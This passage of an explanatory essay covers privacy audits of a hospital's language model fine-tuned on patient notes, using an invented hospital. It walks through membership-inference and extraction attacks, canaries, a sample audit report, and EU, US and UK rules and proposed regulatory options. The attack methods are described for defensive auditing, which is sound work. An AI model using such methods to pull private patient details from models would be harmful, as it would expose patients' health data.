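Canaries may also behave differently from real patients. The attack might flag 19 percent of the included canaries that have three notes but only 1.2 percent of real patients, because the hospital made the canaries unusual on purpose. But a real patient can be vulnerable in a way that nobody thought to imitate, such as having a sister whose chart describes the same rare illness. Very strange canaries can also make the model look safer than it is, because LoRA may be unable to learn them but still memorize a more ordinary note. The hospital should report results for canaries and real patients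 separately.

### Small groups

A low bound on ε for a small group may reflect only the group's size. Suppose 120 of the 12,000 patients have HIV, and a random draw leaves about 90 in training and 30 held out. If the attack flags none of the 30, the false-positive rate for this group could still be as high as 9.5 percent. Even if the attack also flagged all 90 members, the same cautious calculation would support an ε of only 2.1.

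The hospital could hold out half of its patients with HIV, but the model would have fewer of them to learn from. It could also add records of invented patients with HIV to the training data as canaries. The easiest step is for clinicians to read every extraction match for these patients, since one private sentence is enough to establish a leak.

Even if the hospital chooses its groups in advance, testing many of them can produce false alarms. If nothing has leaked and each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, 20 independent tests have a 64 percent chance of producing at least one. Dividing the 5 percent among the groups keeps the overall chance at or below 5 percent but makes real leaks harder to detect.

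### When the audit finds nothing

An audit that finds no leakage covers only the attacks the auditor ran. Lu and colleagues' results on HealthCareMagic show how much a weaker attack can miss. Mitchell and colleagues call low measured leakage "a necessary but often insufficient condition" for considering a model private.

The hospital should keep the model, the training software, the canaries and the list of held-out patients so that it can run new attacks later.

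Privacy loss also adds up across releases. If the hospital releases four models trained on Nora's notes, each with ε = 2, the combined guarantee weakens to ε = 8. With μ, the other measure of privacy loss, four releases at 0.5 combine to 1.0. An attacker can also compare versions. If Nora's notes first entered the training data in April, a sudden rise in their probability between the March and April models could reveal that they were used in training, even if neither model's score looked unusual on its own. Each audit should include attacks that use every earlier version still in circulation.

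An audit should also cover any synthetic notes the developer plans to release. Mitchell and colleagues generated 100,000 emails from their fine-tuned model, trained a second model on them, and attacked that model to reconstruct parts of some original canaries. The synthetic emails leaked much less than the fine-tuned model, but the team had repeated each canary ten times and tested only one size of synthetic dataset.

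### A one-page audit report

The hospital's report could look like this. The last column separates what the hospital measured from what it decided.

| Item | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | About 30,000 notes from 9,000 patients, plus about 2,000 notes from invented patients | Fact |
| Privacy unit | Whole patient | Judgment |
| Attackers considered | Employee, relative at an outside clinic, anyone with the weights | Judgment |
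| Comparison group | 3,000 patients held out at random; word counts could not separate them from members | Measurement |
| Extraction from a note's opening lines | Private details of 2 of 9,000 patients | Measurement |
| Extraction from appointment details | None found in 9,000 patients | Measurement |
| Membership, with probabilities | 36 of 3,000 members and 3 of 3,000 non-members flagged; ε at least 1.1 | Measurement, with stated assumptions |
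| Membership, text only | 9 and 4 flagged; no clear leak | Measurement |
| Canaries | 14 of 496 with one note, 97 of 507 with three notes and 1 of 997 left out flagged | Measurement, used to choose the attack |
| Patients with HIV | 90 members and 30 non-members; too few to rule out a serious leak | Measurement |
| Usefulness | For held-out patients, clinicians accepted 71% of draft letters, compared with 58% from the untuned model | Measurement |
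| Not tested | Attacks that train many comparison models | Fact |
| Acceptable risk | Set by the privacy committee before training | Judgment |
| Next audit | After any retraining, or within 12 months | Judgment |

The report does not settle what the hospital should do. The following decisions are judgments, and another hospital could reasonably be stricter.

The hospital approves the model for internal use, with limits. Only staff who may already open patients' charts can use it, and the hospital keeps logs and blocks the model from outputting the two passages it found. To extract either passage deliberately, someone would need the opening lines of the note, though a clinician could still trigger one by accident. The improvement in the letters seems worth that risk.

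The hospital does not release the interface yet. It first removes the two passages from the training data, retrains the model and repeats the whole audit. If clinicians then find no private details in the extraction test, the hospital offers the model to approved clinics, limits their queries and withholds probabilities. The text-only membership result is no reason to withhold the interface entirely, but it is too imprecise to support opening it to everyone.

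**The hospital would not publish the weights.** An attacker who had them could use the stronger membership attack, and the hospital knows too little about the risk to its patients with HIV. It would reconsider if it could train a useful model with a strict differential-privacy guarantee for each patient. Until then, it could let approved researchers test the model inside the hospital.

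## What do regulators require, and what could they enforce?

The invented hospital decided for itself not to publish its model's weights. As of December 2026, no regulator in the European Union, the United States or the United Kingdom appears to have set a limit on how much patient data a medical model may leak. How European and British law treats a model depends on whether someone could identify a patient from it. American law mostly covers the patient's records and applies to the finished model only in some cases.

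### When Europe treats a model as anonymous

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covers information about identified or identifiable people, but not anonymous information. National authorities enforce it, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) coordinates them. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) explains when an authority should accept that a model is anonymous. The likelihood that someone could extract data about people in the training set directly from the model must be "insignificant", and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. The authority must consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

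The EDPB gives no number for "insignificant", but the likelihood must be insignificant for every person in the data. A low average is therefore not enough if the model exposes a few unusual patients.

Suppose the invented hospital were in Europe. Its model described Nora's fall from the stage when auditors entered the opening lines of her note. If somebody is reasonably likely to have those lines, the model is not anonymous and the GDPR applies to it. The hospital could still use the model legally by treating it much like Nora's chart, which it already holds under the GDPR. It would need a legal basis, proper security and a procedure for patients' requests. Publishing the weights would be far harder to justify, because it would make health data available to everyone.

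The developer must show that the model is anonymous. The EDPB wants documents stating who tested the model, when, how and with what results. If an authority can't confirm from these documents that the protections work, it may conclude that the developer has failed its legal duty to demonstrate compliance. A good test result is evidence of resistance only to the attacks the developer tried. The EDPB also accepts that a model open to the public may need more testing than one only employees can use.

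### Anonymous to whom?

In September 2025, the EU Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that data with names replaced by codes can be personal for the sender and anonymous for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. An EU agency, the Single Resolution Board, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and sent the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the key. The agency still had to tell the commenters that Deloitte would receive their comments, because the comments were personal data in the agency's hands when it collected them.

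By this reasoning, the same weights could be personal data for the hospital that has Nora's chart and anonymous for a university that knows nothing about her. But under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft adopted in July, the weights are personal data for the university too if it is reasonably likely to pass them to someone who could identify Nora. The judgment therefore does little to help a developer who wants to publish weights, since people who could identify Nora, such as her relatives, could download them.

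The draft also contains a legal version of the counterfactual test. When nobody can trace how a system reached a conclusion about a person, the EDPB suggests producing the data again without that person's records. If the conclusion is the same, it came from the wider population and does not count against anonymity. This is close to the idea behind differential privacy, but the draft sets no ε to define how large a difference matters.

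In another example from the draft, someone uses a dataset to infer the salaries of a large organization's staff. The method works well for only one employee, and nothing shows which one. The EDPB does not count this as a successful attack. By that reasoning, a model that printed Nora's real note among many invented ones might pass, unless a membership inference attack could identify the real one.

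The EDPB treats contracts as a supplement to technical protection because people can break or renegotiate them. It also warns that AI agents will make identification easier and recommends rechecking anonymous data periodically. The public consultation on the draft ran until October 30, according to Inside Privacy (2026).

A change to the GDPR itself, proposed by the European Commission in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus package, could have mattered more. It would have redefined personal data so that information would not become personal data for one organization merely because a later recipient could identify someone. A developer unable to identify any patients might then have argued that the GDPR did not cover its model's weights, even if it planned to send the weights to someone who could.

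The EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor opposed the new definition (GRC Report, *EU Data Watchdogs Back Digital Omnibus Simplification*). National governments removed it from a compromise text in May (Truth on the Market, *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, 2026). On October 21, the Council, which represents those governments, announced its agreed position (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), which keeps the existing definition (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). The Council still has to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the existing definition applies for now.

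### What may leave a European secure environment

The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation that came into force in 2025, will let researchers and companies apply to use health records from across the EU for permitted purposes, including training AI. Most of the rules on this reuse take effect in March 2029.

Approved users will have to work inside a secure environment and may download only non-personal data. In practice, they can export a model only if it is anonymous, which under the EDPB's standard means that the likelihood of extracting personal data from it is "insignificant". The regulation does not say how to test a model for leakage, and the EDPB does not define "insignificant". National bodies will have to apply this standard to models trained on millions of records, and one country's body could refuse a model that another would release.

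A user who takes personal health data out of the environment risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, and authorities can exclude a user from the system for up to five years.

### The French method and audit tool

CNIL, the French data protection authority, has gone furthest in telling developers what to do. Its *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) lists signs that a model may contain personal data, including rare or repeated records, many parameters relative to the amount of data, fine-tuning on personal data, and the ability to generate text. The invented hospital's model shows nearly all of these signs. It has 8 billion parameters for about 30,000 real notes, or more than 250,000 parameters per note.

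A developer who finds such signs will usually have to attack the model, starting with the easiest methods. In CNIL's example, a hospital trains a model on public text and then fine-tunes it on medical reports. Simple queries extract personal data from the public text. The hospital may stop there if it assumes that the medical reports are just as easy to extract and protects the model accordingly. Otherwise it must use more difficult attacks to find out how exposed the reports are. This is sensible for a hospital with little money, because it can accept stricter duties instead of paying for more tests.

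CNIL also distinguishes a model from the system around it. A hospital may put a leaky model behind an interface with access limits and filters. If attacks on the whole system show that the remaining likelihood of extracting personal data is insignificant, the use of that system may fall outside the GDPR, even though the GDPR still applies to the model itself. The developer must run attack tests in every such case.

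PANAME, a free software library, should make these tests cheaper. CNIL's *PANAME* (2025) reports that research on attacks is scattered, the available code is hard to use in a business, and there is no standard way to write the tests. CNIL developed the library with the French cybersecurity agency, a government digital unit and researchers led by the institute Inria. They published the first version on December 7, 2026, according to Lausson's *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA* (2026).

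The PANAME library covers membership inference, reconstruction and attribute inference, with or without access to a model's internals. Data Governance Signal's *CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI release PANAME* reports that about thirty companies tried the library before release, and that its makers warn that a clean result does not rule out leaks.

Free software does not remove the main expense, which is computing power, so a small hospital may have the software but be unable to run its best attacks. Some attacks need comparison models. The application form for CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt (AMI)* (2026), a call for testers, included an optional question about whether applicants could supply these models and what would prevent them from doing so.

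### American rules

HIPAA's two de-identification methods suit files of records better than models. HIPAA does not restrict de-identified notes, so it does not restrict a model trained only on them, even if the model later reproduces details from those notes word for word.

When a hospital trains a model on identifiable notes, the weights may themselves be protected health information if someone could reasonably use them to identify a patient. The health department's 2012 guidance on de-identification does not discuss this case. Safe Harbor is of little use here because nobody can search billions of weights for identifiers such as telephone numbers.

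Expert Determination fits better. The expert must conclude that there is only a very small risk of an "anticipated recipient" identifying a patient from the information, alone or combined with other available information. An audit could supply the evidence for that conclusion. Anyone with an internet connection is an anticipated recipient of published weights, so the expert would have to consider Nora's relatives as well as strangers. A relative who downloads the weights and finds Nora's note would not normally violate HIPAA, which does not apply to private individuals.

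The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI that counts as a medical device, such as software that looks for tumors in scans. A model that only drafts discharge letters may not count as one. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that developers describe their training data and address security threats, including data leakage and attacks that infer details from a model. The draft sets no threshold for acceptable leakage, and FDA guidance isn't binding.

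The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has the most drastic penalty, which is making a company delete its models. In 2021 it ordered the photo app company Everalbum to delete facial-recognition models built with users' photos, after accusing the company of misleading people about how it used and kept the photos. Under a similar settlement in 2022, the owner of a weight-loss app for children had to delete algorithms built with data collected without parental consent and pay $1.5 million.

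The FTC objected to how the companies had obtained or used the data, so it did not have to show that either company's models leaked anything. Improper collection or use is easier to prove than memorization. But the agency generally has no authority over nonprofits, and most American hospitals are nonprofit or public, so it is more likely to act against a company that sells a medical model than against the hospital that supplied the notes.

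### British rules

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) applies a test like the European one. Its guidance on AI distinguishes models that contain personal data by design, such as those that store training records, from models that may reveal it by accident. A developer of the second kind of model has to consider whether someone is reasonably likely to succeed in an attack, and should review that judgment as attacks improve. The ICO's motivated intruder test is a starting point for making it.

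Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 makes it a crime to re-identify people in de-identified data without the consent of the organization responsible for it. Researchers have a defense if they were testing whether the de-identification worked, meant no harm and reported what they found within 72 hours. Parliament wrote this defense with datasets in mind, but people who test medical models need the same protection. A similar provision would be useful outside Britain.

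### Five possible rules

Current law mostly requires developers to assess the risk without specifying how much is acceptable. The table compares five more specific rules that a legislature or regulator could adopt.

| Rule | Can an inspector verify it? | An easy way around it | Burden on a small hospital | Does it survive better attacks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ε | Only by examining the training process | Protect notes instead of patients | Heavy | Yes, if ε is small |
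| Ceiling on attack success | Yes, for the attacks tried | Choose a weak attack | Heavy, with few patients to test | No |
| Mandatory published audit | Yes | Audit one version and release another | Moderate with shared help | Only if auditors repeat it |
| Release tiers | Mostly | Claim too low a tier | Light for internal use | Partly |
| Ban on publishing weights | Publication, yes; training data, less easily | Call badly scrubbed notes anonymous | Light, but fewer models to download | Yes for weights, no for interfaces |

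### A fixed ε

If the law required an ε of at most 1 for each patient, an inspector with only the finished model could sometimes catch a violation, as the invented hospital's audit would have done with its lower bound of 1.1. To confirm that a developer had complied, the inspector would also need the training code, the logs and the list of which notes belong to which patient.

Regulators would also need evidence that the logs came from this model. One option is to restart training from a saved version, run a few hundred steps with the same random numbers, and compare the resulting weights with the next saved version. The developer must keep those random numbers secret, because anyone else who has them may be able to subtract the noise.

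The limit should apply per patient rather than per note, and to all of a developer's releases and trial runs combined. Otherwise a developer could meet it while giving Nora much weaker protection.

Requiring the same ε of every hospital would hurt small hospitals most. Suppose two hospitals each publish a count of patients with some disease at ε = 1. The noise changes each count by about one patient on average, which is an error of 0.05 percent for a hospital with 2,000 such patients and 5 percent for one with 20. Training a model is more complicated than counting, but the smaller hospital has the same disadvantage. It might have to train jointly with others or use a model built elsewhere.

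The rule's great strength is that a better attack cannot break a correct guarantee. It loses most of that strength if legislators choose a large ε to satisfy developers, just as a large ε was chosen for the census after data users complained. In 2026 the US Commerce Department banned noise from its statistics, so a rule of this kind may not outlast the government that adopts it.

### A ceiling on attack success

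A ceiling on attack success sounds more concrete because it concerns what an attacker can do. Suppose the ceiling is 1 percent of training-set members identified at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. The hypothetical hospital's model fails if the attacker can see its output probabilities (1.2 percent) but passes if the attacker sees only text (0.3 percent). The law would therefore have to specify the attacker's level of access.

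A legal limit would also have to account for chance. If only the observed rate has to meet the limit, a small practice can pass by luck. Suppose the limit is 1 percent, an attack really identifies 2 percent of members, and the practice tests 100 of them. There is a 40 percent chance that the attack flags no more than one, and the model passes. A hospital that tested 3,000 members would have almost no chance of passing with the same leak.

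The law could instead require 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below 1 percent. A practice that tests 200 members would then fail even if the attack flagged nobody, because the true rate could still be 1.5 percent. It would need to test about 300 members and have none flagged. Small practices with too few members could not prove that their models are safe under this rule, whereas the other rule would let some of their leaks pass.

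The biggest weakness is the choice of attack. One attack on ClinicalBERT identified about five times as many training-set members as another, so a developer allowed to choose would pick the weaker one. If the regulator names the attack, developers can train their models to resist it while leaving other leaks in place. The regulator would have to update its list of attacks constantly, so an unchanged model could pass in March and fail in June.

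If a model exceeds the ceiling under any sound test, the regulator still has good grounds to stop the release, but staying below the ceiling does not show that a model is safe.

### A mandatory published audit

An inspector can check fairly easily that an audit took place. The developer can hand over the model, the canaries and the list of patients kept out of training, and the inspector can rerun the attacks. If the developer retrains the model after the audit, the digital fingerprint of its weights file will no longer match the one in the report.

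A developer could still hire a lenient auditor, try ten attacks and report only the weakest one's results, or report leakage only for the average patient. Regulators can make this harder by requiring the developer to register the attacks and patient groups before the audit and auditors to publish results for every attack they ran.

If the invented hospital published everything, including the fact that it could extract two patients' details from the opening lines of their notes, curious people would start looking for the notes. The hospital should send the full report to the regulator and publish only the main results until it has repaired the model.

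HIPAA gives American hospitals a reason to avoid audits, because its Safe Harbor provision does not cover a hospital that knows its scrubbed notes could still identify someone. A hospital may gain that knowledge if it tests a model trained on those notes and the model reproduces an identifying detail, such as a story about a wedding. Hospitals that never test are therefore legally safer, an advantage that mandatory audits would remove.

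For a family practice with 2,000 patients, an audit is expensive and not very informative. If the practice keeps a quarter of its patients out of training, it has 500 non-members and cannot establish a false-positive rate below about 0.6 percent. Several practices could train and audit one model together, or a trusted research environment could run the audit for them.

### Release tiers

A tiered rule would require more protection when more people can reach the model. The lightest tier might cover use by a hospital's own staff, the next tier might cover access through an interface for approved clinics, and the strictest might cover publication of the weights. British custodians have proposed something similar in RELEASE-AI, and the EDPB's distinction between public and internal models would already support such a rule in Europe.

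An inspector can check much of this from outside by trying to open an account, sending more queries than the limit allows, and seeing whether the interface returns probabilities. Checking who has copies of the weights is harder. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so an employee could carry it out on a memory stick. For this reason, the EDPB wants developers to consider people who were never supposed to have access.

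Developers will be tempted to claim a lower tier than they should. For example, a company could call its interface "restricted" and approve everyone who applies. The rule should therefore set tiers by facts such as the number of users and the output they receive, and add a step for sensitive groups such as patients with HIV.

For a small hospital that only wants to help its own staff write letters, this is probably the most affordable rule that requires any testing. When someone publishes a better attack, the hospital can also withdraw a hosted model, move it to a stricter tier or retest it.

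### A ban on publishing weights

A ban on publishing model weights trained on identifiable patient records would stop future attackers from getting a copy, without anyone having to predict their attacks. It would not protect patients from leaks through the model's interface.

An inspector can see that a company has published a model, but not what the company trained it on. To check the training data, the regulator would need a signed record of it and the power to compare that record with the company's files. Models that other people build from the first one are also hard to trace. CNIL has a public tool for exploring the family trees of open models, which it improved in August, according to its *AI* (2026). The tool can help an inspector find descendants, at least those whose makers declare which model they built from.

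Depending on how it defines "identifiable", a ban on publishing models trained on identifiable patient data could be too narrow or too broad. If the word means roughly what it does under HIPAA's Safe Harbor, a developer can delete the names, leave in details that could still identify a patient, such as a bus or a wedding mentioned in the notes, and publish the model. If it has the GDPR's meaning, the ban may cover nearly every model trained on clinical notes, including research models built from the de-identified MIMIC records. A developer could also use a private model to train a second one and publish only the second. The ban should therefore cover models derived from the first, including added LoRA weights, unless the developer can show that the derivation method protects patients.

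Small hospitals could easily obey the ban on publishing model weights, because few of them publish models. But they benefit when others publish weights, because they can run those models on their own computers without sending patients' data to a company. A total ban would make them more dependent on large suppliers. An exception for models trained with differential privacy at a small ε per patient would keep some open models available and give developers a reason to improve private training.

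### Proof or judgment?

The best argument for formal guarantees is that regulators don't know who will attack a model or how. Differential privacy holds against a patient's relative, a company with a large database, and attacks that haven't been invented yet. It also spares the regulator from arguing with each developer about which attacks are "reasonably likely". The developer's lawyers can dispute a term like that, and they will usually know more about the model than the inspector does.

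Supporters of risk-based judgment can answer that ε measures neither harm to patients nor the model's benefit. The same ε applies to a broken wrist and an HIV diagnosis. A strict ε may also make the model miss a rare disease, which harms the patients who go undiagnosed. A regulator who can consider the setting might reasonably allow a leaky model inside one hospital and forbid a much less leaky one on the internet.

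Both arguments are right, but about different releases. Regulators can rely on judgment for hosted models because a hospital can switch one off the day after a mistake comes to light. Nobody can undo a mistaken decision to publish weights, so regulators should demand a guarantee for those releases. **The most enforceable combination would ban the publication of weights trained on patient records, except with a small ε per patient, and require audits and tiers for hosted models.** This would mainly restrict researchers who want to share open models, and some useful models would stay unpublished. It would restrict them much less if there were evidence that private training can preserve accuracy at a small ε.

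A published model can leak much more than membership. A general hospital could fairly object that the exception is too strict for its model because its membership lists reveal little, but it could still offer the model through an interface.

### Who would audit, and what would happen next?

Developers know their models best but have the most to lose from a bad result, so their own statements are not enough. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires providers of high-risk systems to declare that they comply with data protection law, but the EDPB does not treat this declaration as conclusive. Commercial auditors are more independent, although they depend on developers for their next contract. Regulators have legal powers but few people who can run a likelihood-ratio attack.

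Trusted research environments are the most promising auditors for models trained on their data. They have the records, and some, like HIC in Dundee, already attack models before release. A regulator could also approve them to audit models for nearby hospitals, assign auditors rather than let developers choose them, and repeat a random share of the audits itself.

The auditor needs the weights, the training code, the original public model and the lists of members and non-members. Without the lists, they can't tell a memorized note from a lucky guess. They should work inside the hospital's secure environment, because copying 40,000 patient notes to a consultant's laptop adds a new risk. CNIL told PANAME's testers that the tests may themselves involve personal data, and that testers must restrict access, keep records and not use the results to make decisions about individuals.

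CNIL, France's data protection authority, requires a developer whose model leaks to prevent further extraction and consider whether the leak is a data breach. If it is, and it may put people at risk, the developer has 72 hours to notify CNIL, and must also tell the patients if the risk is high. The developer isn't necessarily at fault if it did a proper analysis and nobody could have foreseen the new attack. Even then, CNIL may still require it to retrain or withdraw the model, depending on how serious the incident is. This approach is better than punishing every leak that an audit finds, which would lead developers to look for auditors who find nothing.

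Heavy fines make more sense for developers who skip the audit, hide a result or lie about the training data. The size of the fine should depend on how often regulators check. Suppose a company saves €200,000 by not auditing. If the chance of being caught is 2 percent, the fine must exceed €10 million before cheating costs more, on average, than it saves. If random inspections catch one offender in five, the fine only has to exceed €1 million. Frequent inspections would therefore allow fines that a small hospital could survive.

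Regulators should still be able to order a model's deletion in the worst cases, such as when a developer used records without permission. Deletion works well for a hosted model, but it does not remove the copies of published weights that other people already have.
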